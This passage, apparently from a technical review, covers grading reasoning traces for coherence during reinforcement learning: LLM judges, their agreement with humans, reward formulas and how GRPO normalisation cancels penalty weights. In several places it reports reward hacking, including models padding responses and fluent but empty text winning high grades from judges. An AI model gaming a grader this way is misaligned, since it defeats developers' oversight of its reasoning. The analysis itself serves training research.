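DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Judging whether a step was correct was also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. They also worried about reward hacking, because retraining the reward model to counter it would take more compute and complicate the process. They still thought such models were useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search.

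Later work has reduced the labelling problem but not removed it. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic step labels can still be worse than those from people or language-model judges, though it helps to keep only the labels on which several methods agree. The survey also describes PRIME, which avoids separate step labels by inferring step rewards from final answers alone, and updates the reward model during training. But this ties the reward even more closely to correct answers, so it would do little to discourage a strange step that leads to one.

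### Why meaning is hard to grade

There is no exact test for coherence in prose, so a judge can only be checked against human judgements, and people disagree. Lee and Hockenmaier define a step as coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. They call such judgements inherently subjective. Two research teams annotated the same set of science explanations, and only one counted "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step.

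The best evidence on how experts disagree comes from a related task. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, AI safety, politics and other fields without answer keys. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, correctness and strength. For a test set of 52 critiques, raters worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail. Discussion reduced all but three of them to 0.3 or less.

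This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from missing context, which is fairly encouraging for anyone writing a rubric. A trace rarely states what its reader is expected to know, so the rubric should state it. But it also means that one person's quick rating is a poor standard for testing a judge.

Judges can also accept a bad argument that sounds right. One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from two factual premises. The first is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the moral content comes from the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, even though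 it wrote in its explanation that the premise describes a belief.

Letting the judge reason for longer didn't reliably help. When Cooper and colleagues turned on extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are smaller than the margins of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn extended thinking mainly on maths and code, and that it doesn't carry over to this task.

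Style can also mislead a judge. *TRACE* (2026) cites work in which models won many comparisons by matching a judge's stylistic preferences, without reasoning well. Its own method scores the structure of an argument, such as whether claims have support, and agreed with a language-model judge on only 64% of maths comparisons. Either method could be wrong in the other 36%, so the result mainly shows that the choice of grader matters. Length doesn't always mislead a judge, though. Pathak and colleagues found traces in which Phi-4-Reasoning solved the problem and then repeated itself, and in a published example GPT-4o-mini gave such a trace 2 out of 5 for coherence.

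The judge may also be less capable than the model it grades. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two groups of Korean lawyers agreed strongly with each other on which legal issues a trace had covered and resolved correctly. Stronger language models also agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models agreed only to a limited extent, so a detailed rubric doesn't make up for a judge that can't follow the subject.

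### How closely judges agree with people

Raw agreement can be very misleading. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a formal check and a language-model judge both decided whether the records of an AI agent's tool use supported its answers. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 cases, which sounds respectable. But the formal check approved only 20.9% of answers and the judge only 6.4%, so two graders that said no at those rates without looking at the answers would often agree by chance:

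chance agreement = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here κ is (0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754), or 0.09, so the two graders agreed barely more often than chance would predict, given that both tended to answer no.

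Agreement between judges and people varies widely with the question. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) asked a simple one, whether the model mostly tried to solve the problem or concluded that no solution existed. It reports a κ of 0.94 between a judge and each of two human annotators, who had a κ of 0.96 with each other. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels reasoning about demographic groups, κ was between 0.64 and 0.84 for labels such as overthinking, but between 0.30 and 0.46 for others, such as whether the trace acknowledged a bias. The researchers dropped two more labels because κ stayed below 0.3. A developer should therefore measure agreement on each criterion separately, since the average could be high even if the judge can't apply one of them.

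To check the judge's marks for reasoning quality, Pathak and colleagues had ten people label 500 traces. The judge's mark was within 1 point of the human mark 78% of the time. This is a lenient test on a 5-point scale, because two graders choosing marks at random would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 between the judge's marks and the human marks is better evidence, but each trace had only one human annotator, so we don't know how well people would have agreed with one another. The traces also came from nine models of very different ability, so, as with the Alignment Score, the correlation is weak evidence that the judge can rank attempts by one model.

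*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested judges on traces in which models plan experiments. When scores were averaged for each model, the judge's ranking of the models on one criterion correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.862 and 0.920. But the paper describes the scores of individual traces, which GRPO would use, as noisy.

### Checking a grader before training

Developers sometimes skip this check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a model on a judge's rubric scores and acknowledged that it had not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges. It did find that the score rose on questions outside the training set, so the model learned something general. But that could be a general way to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers.

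A proper check of the grader starts with traces that people have labelled. The traces should come from the model the developer intends to train and include several attempts at each question, so that the test resembles the comparisons GRPO will make. At least two people should label each trace independently, because their agreement with each other is a reasonable target for the judge. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique. At 10 minutes per trace, two people labelling 200 traces would need about 67 hours in total. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judges on answers to questions, used three expert annotators for each of 1,994 samples.

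The developer can then edit sound traces in ways that have a known effect. The examples use the grooming problem.

| Edit | Example | What the semantic cost should do |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a number | "$100 − $40 = $70" | Rise |
| Delete a needed step | Remove the calculation of the $30 discount | Rise if the next line no longer makes sense to the intended reader |
| Shuffle the steps | Put "$100 − $30 = $70" before the line that introduces the discount | Rise |
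| Reword without changing the meaning | "After the discount, John's bill comes to $70" | Stay the same |
| Add empty reassurance | "Let me check this carefully. Yes, this is correct." | Not fall |

A trace with a deleted step needs a human check, because people often leave out obvious steps and Lee and Hockenmaier found no agreement on how much a writer may omit. Shuffling the steps is more clear-cut, although some can be reordered without harm.

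The developer has to compare the grader's response to planted errors with its response to rewrites. Suppose that rewording a trace changes the penalty by 0.05 on average in either direction, and that swapping a number to make an equation false raises it by 0.04. The grader is then more sensitive to wording than to the error, and training would mostly reward a style. The cosine-similarity check that Frias tested failed in this way. A judge should do better, but the developer can't assume that it will.

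The developer should repeat these tests during training, as the model's writing changes and may start to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

### A judge for conceptual arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post on work from 2026, includes several of these checks. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the dataset from Cooper and colleagues to rate critiques. The judge grades short arguments written for a reader rather than reasoning traces, but both tasks require a model to assess meaning without an answer key.

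In this method, the judge is prompted for a single digit from 0 to 9. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 6 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each, the rating is 6.5. This takes one pass through the model, gives the same result every time and produces few ties. In training, the target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so a small error is penalized less than a large one.

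The main measure uses pairs of critiques of the same argument. The judge's error is 0 if it orders a pair correctly, and the gap between the expert's two ratings if it reverses the order. Like GRPO, this measure depends only on comparisons between responses to the same text.

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen judge had an error of 0.108 when it rated in one pass and 0.100 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts, so skipping the reasoning made little difference. The difference was somewhat larger for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it. Fine-tuning improved the Qwen judge on all five data splits and closed about half of the gap to Opus.

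Most of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 critiques by language models and 42 by people at 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge gave 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones a score of 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. The untrained judge may have rewarded a fluent, confident style. But the dataset's creators had chosen some of the model-written critiques because other judges overrated them, which would also widen the gap between model-written and human-written critiques.

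The researchers tested the trained judge on rewritten critiques to check whether it had merely learned to penalize a certain style. It still outperformed the untrained judge, and both gave the rewrites nearly the same ratings as the originals. Mandarin translations were harder, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. Longer training may fix this. On one split, increasing training from three passes through the data to twelve reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

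The rewrite test is useful, but passing it doesn't show that a judge's ratings are accurate. The untrained judge passed it too, while giving high marks to nearly a third of the worst model-written critiques. The post doesn't include a matching test with planted errors, in which a small edit ruins a good critique and the rating should fall. Its researchers also haven't trained a model against the judge yet, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when they do.

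### How accurate the grader has to be

A grader doesn't need to be perfect to be useful in training. If a yes-or-no grader makes random errors 20% of the time, it passes a good trace with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The average difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours the good trace, and training averages over many samples.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how far this holds with real graders. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a language model, which they call a verifier, decided whether the response met each criterion. They selected 12 verifiers and measured how closely each agreed with three frontier models, which also scored the trained models at the end.

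Their measure of agreement, F1, is 1 when a verifier and the reference model mark exactly the same criteria as met. Higher agreement didn't always produce a better trained model. On the full set of medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and 0.46 with Grok. Training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B gave 0.45. Averaged over all three fields, Gemma 4 26B gave 95% of the improvement from the best verifier in each setting, and grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the frontier models.

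The title somewhat overstates the evidence. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so a developer with a new task wouldn't know in advance which cheap verifier to use. Their simple rule for choosing one by accuracy and price captured only 46% of the improvement on the full medical set. Training with the weakest verifier, which had an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical questions, left the smallest model well below where it started. Training with Qwen3 8B as the verifier also made the model worse, even though Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, about 0.76. They also didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure the effect of chance.

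It is doubtful whether the finding carries over to a coherence penalty. Plesner and colleagues graded responses using rubrics with specific criteria for each question, about 12 per medical task in the sample they used to estimate costs. Errors on individual criteria can partly cancel in the total, whereas a single overall coherence score has no other criteria to offset its errors. Judging whether each step follows is also harder than checking whether a response mentions a particular symptom.

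The kind of grading error matters more than the error rate. Random errors weaken the training signal, but a grader that consistently scores confident prose too highly pushes the model in the same wrong direction at every update, and more samples won't correct this. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether their models learned to exploit this kind of bias. Consistent errors are probably more common in grading reasoning traces, given how the untrained conceptual judge treated fluent but empty critiques.

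A bad grader can do less damage through a coherence penalty with a low weight, because the penalty only adjusts a reward for correctness, whereas the verifier in those experiments supplied the whole reward. This doesn't hold when every answer in a group is right. A grader that needs little compute is a reasonable starting point for a coherence penalty, but only if it has passed the planted-error and rewrite tests on the traces it will score.

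### The cost of judging every trace

A full training run in Plesner and colleagues' study produces about 96,000 responses. At the prices they recorded, grading all of them would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer running Gemma 4 26B on its own hardware would need about 14 hours on one H100 GPU. Pathak and colleagues paid about $12 to have GPT-4o-mini judge 13,500 traces. At that rate, judging 96,000 would cost about $85.

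Reasoning traces can be longer than these responses. Suppose each trace has 8,000 tokens and the question and rubric add 500. Gemma 4 26B processed about 5,500 tokens per medical task, so at the same cost per token, one verdict on each of 96,000 traces would cost about $67 or take 21 H100-hours. Most projects that can train a model could afford this.

Scoring each step separately costs more. If a trace has 100 steps and the judge rereads everything up to the current step each time, it processes about 450,000 tokens per trace, and the total rises to roughly $3,500. Storing the results of earlier reading would avoid most of this cost, as would using a process reward model, which can score every step in one pass. A judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict costs more, since models generate text more slowly than they read it.

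Cheap judges may also fail on hard cases, where the developer needs them most. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, which differs from grading prose. Over the whole test set, one judge cost 42 times less than another and was only about 3 percentage points less accurate. On the hard cases, Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $100 for the full set, was right 69.7% of the time, while the best judge costing under $3 was right 57.0% of the time.

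A developer could compromise by using a cheap judge for every trace and an expensive one for a random sample. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, having Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 1% of the 96,000 responses would cost about $128. If the two judges began to disagree more as training went on, the developer would have a reason to stop training and read the traces.

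## Writing the score into the training objective

A model can learn different things from the same semantic cost, depending on how the developer combines it with correctness. In the formulas below, *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *s* is the semantic cost from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight. The table applies five reward forms to the four outputs from the grooming example, with λ = 0.5. The two clear traces have a semantic cost of 0.1, and the other two have 0.6.

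| Form | Reward | Clear, right | Clumsy, right | Clear, wrong | Confused, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cost | *c* − λ*s* | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Multiply | *c* × (1 − *s*) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge right answers only | 1 − λ*s* if right, −1 if wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 | −1 | −1 |
| Charge above a threshold of 0.3 | *c* − λ × max(0, *s* − 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.15 |
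| Power mean with *p* = 0.2 | (0.7*c*^*p* + 0.3(1 − *s*)^*p*)^(1/*p*) | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

All five forms reward a clear right answer more than a clumsy one, so they differ mainly in how they treat wrong answers. If every sampled answer is wrong, subtraction still reinforces the clearest trace. That could help an overseer who wants to read the model's failed attempts, but it also teaches the model to write clear arguments for wrong answers. The threshold form does the same, but only when some traces exceed the limit.

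Multiplication gives all wrong answers the same reward, so a group with no right answers produces no update. *ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty only to right answers, which also leaves the wrong ones tied. Its reward of −1 for a wrong answer widens the gap between right and wrong answers, which roughly halves the effect of the penalty when a group contains both. Neither method trains the model to improve its wording when every attempt fails. Jose found more illegible text on harder questions, so these failed attempts may be the ones that most need the penalty.

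### Adding the score to the reward

The coherence reward with the best-known results is the one for keeping to one language. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, it is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

language reward = target-language words / all words

DeepSeek-AI added the share of reasoning words in the target language directly to the final reward, which has the same effect as subtracting the share of other words with a weight of 1. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the target language can't score higher than a right answer with reasoning in mixed languages.

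The measure takes little compute but is easy to inflate with filler. A trace with 90 English words and 10 Chinese words scores 0.90, and adding 100 more English words raises the score to 0.95 without removing any Chinese.

DeepSeek-AI measured the effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy with the reward was about the same on maths and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces. It published the comparison only as curves for one model, so it is hard to tell whether the loss on coding was due to chance.

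DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at that stage. This agrees with the SPAR experiments, in which a high temperature was the most effective way to produce gibberish. A developer should probably try a lower temperature before adding a penalty.

### Multiplying by the score

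Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained models that reason about images. A judge model gave each trace a mark of 0 or 1 on three criteria:

- Logic: the trace sets up the problem properly and contains no contradictions or calculation errors.
- Grounding: its claims agree with the image, the question and general knowledge.
- Answer consistency: the answer follows from the trace.

The thinking score is the average of the three marks, and the total reward is:

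reward = 0.9 × (mode × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

Here "mode" is 1 if the model correctly chose between reasoning at length and answering directly. If the mode and format are right, a correct answer with two of the three marks earns 0.70, and a wrong answer earns 0.10 however good its trace is. A correct answer with no marks also earns 0.10 in this case, so a judge that wrongly rejects a trace can remove the whole reward for solving the problem.

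Shu and colleagues compared this product with an average of the mode, thinking and answer scores. Under the average, a wrong answer with full marks for thinking and mode gets 0.67, while a right answer with zero for both gets 0.33.

| Reward | MathVision (%) | LogicVista (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward without the thinking score | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of mode, thinking and answer | 46.1 | 60.7 |
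| Product of mode, thinking and answer | 49.4 | 63.8 |

Multiplying the judge's marks into the reward helped, but averaging them in gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. The average also gave two thirds of the weight to thinking and mode, so an additive reward that gave them less weight might have worked.

Yes-or-no marks also worked better than continuous scores from 0 to 1, by 2.1 to 4.4 points on three benchmarks. Shu and colleagues think judges can't consistently tell a trace that deserves 0.7 from one that deserves 0.8, which adds noise to training. Changing the weights of the three criteria changed results by less than a point.

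A smaller multiplier appears in work on latent reasoning, in which a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of writing words. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zheng and Lee (2026) trained a decoder to translate these vectors into equations. Their method, ATP-Latent, measures coherence as the share of decoded equations whose result appears again in a later equation or in the answer. For the grooming problem, "100 × 0.3 = 30" followed by "100 − 30 = 70" and an answer of 70 scores 1, because both results appear again. If the second equation were "100 − 40 = 60" and the answer were still 70, the score would be 0.

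reward = (1 + 0.1 × coherence) × correctness + 0.5 × format

A right answer in the required format receives a reward between 1.5 and 1.6, and a wrong one receives at most 0.5. Trained with this reward, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 45.8% to 47.7% on average over four sets of arithmetic problems. Zheng and Lee report that validation accuracy was lower without the coherence factor, but they show this only as a curve.

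They also trained a model on coherence and format alone, without checking any answers, and it reached 46.7%. This probably worked because coherent traces were already more likely to be right. Before reinforcement learning, the average coherence score, normalised within each group, was 0.26 for right answers and −0.33 for wrong ones. Jose found almost no such relationship between legibility and correctness in QwQ's prose, so the result may not extend to written traces. The measure tests only whether the model reuses its results, so a trace that states "100 − 30 = 80" and then answers 80 would pass.

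### Taking a power mean

A power mean combines correctness and coherence with an adjustable exponent, *p*. At *p* = 1 it is an ordinary weighted average, and the clear wrong answer in the opening table would receive a reward of 0.27. That reward falls to 0.002 at *p* = 0.2 and to zero when *p* is zero or below. Lowering *p* therefore reduces how much a good trace can compensate for a wrong answer. A high *p* makes the reward depend mostly on whichever score is larger.

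*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a power mean with a measure of coherence taken from the model's gradients. The method computes gradients for the links from the question to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and directly from the question to the answer. For the link from trace to answer, the gradient shows how much the log-probability of the answer would change if the vectors for the words in the trace changed slightly.

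Raw gradients also depend on length and formatting. To correct for this, the method shuffles the earlier text four times, recomputes the gradients and removes the directions that remain strong after shuffling. Each link's score, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining gradient that lies along its main direction. A Qwen model's responses grew to the 2,048-token limit without the shuffling step but stayed well below that limit with it.

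This kind of coherence depends on whether the question influences the trace and the trace influences the answer. It is therefore closer to faithfulness than to readable meaning, and a trace written in a private vocabulary could score well.

The final reward weights accuracy at 0.7 and each of the three links at 0.1, with *p* = 0.2. Llama 3 8B averaged 43.8% on four test sets after GRPO with the accuracy score alone and 49.4% with the combined reward. In separate comparisons, the same method reached 50.7%, while *p* = 1 gave 46.2% and *p* = 10 gave 42.9%. Dropping any one of the links reduced the average to between 28% and 32%, below the untrained model's 43.6%. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because the models raised their reward by writing longer responses.

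The accuracy score in these experiments measured how similar the answer's text was to the reference answer, so "$130" could earn partial credit when the right answer was "$70". With a yes-or-no judge instead, the average fell to 43.0%. The method may therefore work less well with the 0-or-1 rewards that most reasoning models train on.

### Putting the cost in the loss

A developer can also leave the reward alone and add the cost to the loss:

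loss = GRPO loss + λ × cost

A score can be written directly into the training objective only if the optimiser can calculate how each parameter affects the score. It can do this for KL divergence, which depends on the model's word probabilities, but not for a judge's mark on a finished trace. Changing the parameters changes how likely the model is to produce that trace, but not the mark it received.

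A loss term applies equally to traces with right and wrong answers, and GRPO doesn't rescale it, so the term keeps the weight it was given. A strong term can still discourage useful new steps, as the strong KL penalty probably did in Jiao and colleagues' experiments.

### When every answer in the group is right

GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weight of a cost in the reward. Suppose a model gives four right answers to one question, with semantic costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the developer subtracts the weighted cost:

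| Semantic cost | Reward, λ = 0.2 | Advantage, λ = 0.2 | Reward, λ = 0.02 | Advantage, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | +1.34 | 0.998 | +1.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | +0.45 | 0.996 | +0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | −0.45 | 0.994 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | −1.34 | 0.992 | −1.34 |

The second weight is a tenth of the first, but the advantages are identical. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, a multiplier shared by the whole group scales both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. What remains is:

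advantage = (mean cost − *s*) / standard deviation of the costs

Without the penalty, this group would produce no update. With it, training makes two right answers less probable.

The size of the differences cancels too. Penalties of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 would produce the same four advantages. If the traces were equally coherent and the grader's scores differed only by chance, the model would still receive a full-sized update towards whichever trace scored best. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, the division keeps only the sign of the difference.

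The penalty works much more as the developer intended when a group has both right and wrong answers. Suppose the traces with costs of 0.3 and 0.4 had wrong answers. With λ = 0.2, the four advantages would be about +1.02, +0.98, −0.98 and −1.02. The gap between the two right answers would be 0.04, compared with 0.89 in the all-right group. Lowering λ to 0.02 would shrink the gap to 0.004, so in a mixed group λ does control how strongly the penalty separates right answers.

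The problem grows as the model improves. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all 16 samples in a group will be correct about 19% of the time. This rises to 44% at 95% accuracy and 85% at 99%. A penalty that has little effect early in training can therefore determine most of the updates on easy questions later, even if the developer never changes λ. When the penalty is subtracted, the same thing happens on questions the model always gets wrong.

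Multiplication doesn't prevent this when every answer in a group is right, and the 0.1 in ATP-Latent's reward cancels in the same way in such a group. Zheng and Lee suggest that the coherence factor helps because it reweights the right answers, and Xiong and colleagues also present the comparison among right answers as a benefit of GRPO. It is a benefit if small differences in the grader's scores are reliable, because these groups then provide useful training that would otherwise be lost. If the differences are mostly noise, the developer needs to restore the weight.

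### Restoring the weight

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. In the example where all answers are right, the advantages become +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 with λ = 0.2, and a tenth of those values with λ = 0.02. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that removing the division also changes how much questions of different difficulty count in training. It may not improve results, since *GDPO* (2026) found that it improved neither convergence nor final performance in experiments with several rewards.

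DAPO, the GRPO variant that Sullivan and Koller used, leaves out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This would prevent the penalty from becoming the only training signal in those groups, but only if the filter is based on correctness. A filter that removes groups with identical total rewards would keep the all-right group, because its answers receive different penalties.

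A threshold reduces the number of groups the penalty affects. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the four traces in the example is penalized, so the group produces no update. But the threshold doesn't control how strong the penalty is once it applies. If one trace exceeded the threshold, at 0.51, its advantage would be −1.73 and the others would each have +0.58, for any positive λ.

Another remedy is to normalise correctness and coherence separately before adding them:

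advantage = normalised correctness + λ × normalised coherence

When every answer is right, the correctness part is zero and the coherence part runs from −1.34λ to +1.34λ. With λ = 0.2, the largest advantage is 0.27. The grader's noise still gets rescaled, but λ limits its effect. In a mixed group, however, the penalty is stronger than under plain subtraction. In the earlier example, the gap between the two right answers would be 0.18 instead of 0.04, so a developer who switches methods should choose the weight again.

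Some experimental evidence supports normalising the rewards separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained models on two rewards that need no answer key, one for agreement among sampled answers and one for the model's certainty. Adding them before normalising lowered accuracy, because the certainty reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the update. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) also normalises its rewards separately, because a format reward that models quickly learn to earn can otherwise dilute the accuracy reward.

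Separate normalisation also preserves differences between outputs whose rewards add up to the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when rewards are added before normalisation, every combination with the same weighted sum gets the same advantage. This is why plain GRPO gives the clumsy right answer and the clear wrong one the same advantage in the grooming example at λ = 2.

None of these experiments tested a semantic penalty. If the grader's scores are noisy, it is probably safest to start by penalising only correct answers, using a threshold, and either leaving out the division or normalising separately. The developer should also record how often all the answers in a group are correct, since that shows how much influence the grader has.

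### Charging the whole trace or each step

GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so penalizing one confused sentence also penalizes the sound steps around it.

When a grader scores individual steps, the developer has to decide how to combine the scores. Adding up the step penalties disadvantages longer reasoning, while averaging them lets good steps dilute a bad one. One step with a penalty of 0.6 among nine perfect ones gives an average of 0.06, and ten more steps that are empty but incur no penalty reduce it to 0.03. Using only the worst step's penalty avoids both problems, but a single mistake by the grader can then determine the whole penalty.

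*Pixelis* computes the cosine similarity of each pair of neighbouring steps in its image-tool agent's trace, standardises the values and sums them into one reward for the whole trace. Each step that is more similar to its neighbour than average adds to the reward, so the agent can increase its reward by adding such steps. A separate penalty on overlong chains limits this.

Alternatively, the developer can charge each step separately:

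advantage of the tokens in step *k* = outcome advantage − λ × cost of step *k*

With an outcome advantage of +1 and λ = 0.5, tokens in a step with a cost of 0.6 would have an advantage of +0.7, and tokens in a step with zero cost would keep +1. The cost isn't divided by the group's standard deviation, so λ doesn't cancel out.

Penalizing individual steps is more precise than penalizing the whole trace, but it requires the grader to find the step at fault. If step 2 gives the discount as $30 and step 9 gives it as $40, a contradiction test flags the pair without showing which step is wrong. Step 9 may also be correcting step 2. Penalizing each step for later faults as well would account for early mistakes that cause later confusion, but the first steps of a long trace would then receive most of the penalty. If the grader is unreliable, a whole-trace penalty may do less harm.

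### Changes that cancel out

Scoring the change from one step to the next creates another problem, which Xiong and colleagues demonstrate with a reward based on uncertainty. Their aim was shorter reasoning, and their measure doesn't depend on meaning, but the mathematics applies to any score. They measure the entropy *H* of the model's next-token probabilities after each step and define the change as the previous value minus the current one. Adding up the changes gives:

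(*H*₁ − *H*₂) + (*H*₂ − *H*₃) + … + (*H*ₜ₋₁ − *H*ₜ) = *H*₁ − *H*ₜ

The intermediate values cancel, so the score depends only on the first and last values. A trace whose uncertainty falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 scores 1.5, and so does one that goes from 2.0 to 0.5, back up to 2.5 and down to 0.5.

Their solution carries part of each change forward in a running total *S*, which starts at zero. At each step, *S* becomes 0.9 times its previous value plus the new change, and the reward is the sum of all the values of *S*. The steady trace now scores 2.81 and the erratic one 2.27. This gives more weight to early reductions in uncertainty, whether or not the decline is steady. A trace that goes from 2.0 to 0.2, then 1.0, then 0.5 would score 3.86, more than the steady one, even though its uncertainty rises partway through.

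For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the full reward cut average response length on four benchmarks from about 8,500 tokens to 2,800 and raised accuracy from 58.1% to 68.0%. On the GPQA science questions, responses averaged 11,300 tokens originally, 10,000 with the version that cancels, and 2,500 with the full reward. The version that cancels still raised average accuracy to about 63.4%, which is more than half of the full improvement, with little shortening. The correctness reward probably explains much of that gain. When Xiong and colleagues removed it and kept the uncertainty reward, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 43.3% to 23.3%.

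A drift penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer measures each step's distance from the question, then adds every increase in that distance to the penalty and subtracts every decrease. A trace that goes from the grooming bill to dog shows and back might have distances of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The changes are +0.5, +0.2 and −0.7, which add up to zero, so the detour isn't penalized. Counting only the increases would give a penalty of 0.7.

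## What the penalty costs in accuracy and how to find out

A coherence penalty gives the model something to pursue besides right answers, so it could lower accuracy. Sullivan and Koller argue that some loss is unavoidable. Their Theorem 3 states that for any limit on drift from human language, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The proof compares two models:

1. A perfect model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so every other answer has a probability of zero.
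2. People sometimes give those other answers. Drift is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something people might write, so the perfect model has infinite drift.
3. Now take the best model within some finite limit on drift. It can't be the perfect model, so its expected reward is lower.
4. Mix the two, for example by letting the perfect model write 1% of the outputs. The expected reward goes up.
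5. The mixture must exceed the limit, or the limited model would not have been the best one within it. But its drift is still finite, because it gives every output some probability. A limit set at that drift allows the higher reward.

The proof works, but only because Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time whatever trace they write, and a model writes the same traces as people, with the same probabilities. If the model is right 90% of the time, its drift comes entirely from the answers:

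drift = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31

At 99% accuracy the drift is 1.18, and at 99.9% it is 2.09, though the traces are identical. The perfect model in the proof can write any traces, including human ones. If the limit applied only to traces, a model could have zero drift and the highest possible reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a penalty on the trace has to reduce accuracy.

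Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that changing the link between a trace and its answer changes what the trace means. If a model wrote human-like traces but gave right answers on a problem that people usually get wrong, it would often follow a bad argument with a good answer, so its trace would no longer mean what a person would take it to mean. This reply is good for very hard problems but weaker for problems that people can solve, where a model could improve by writing only the sound solutions that people already write. Every trace would be ordinary and every answer would follow from its trace, but the drift would be infinite because the model never made the human mistakes.

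The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is. Sullivan and Koller accept that some tasks may need very little drift, and they had not yet tested the theorem by experiment. It compares the best possible models under each limit, which real training doesn't reach. A penalty could even raise accuracy if it steered training towards better reasoning, so developers have to measure its effect on accuracy.

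### A trial that isolates the penalty

The basic design is to train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint, with the same questions, seed and compute, varying only the reward. Each copy is called an arm.

| Arm | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| No penalty | The accuracy and semantic cost to compare with |
| Coherence penalty at several weights | How accuracy changes as the penalty gets stronger |
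| Length penalty that produces equally short traces | Whether shorter traces explain the effect |
| Coherence scores shuffled among the traces in each group | Whether any extra signal of that size has the same effect |
| Fine-tuning on clean traces, then no penalty | Whether the developer needs the penalty |

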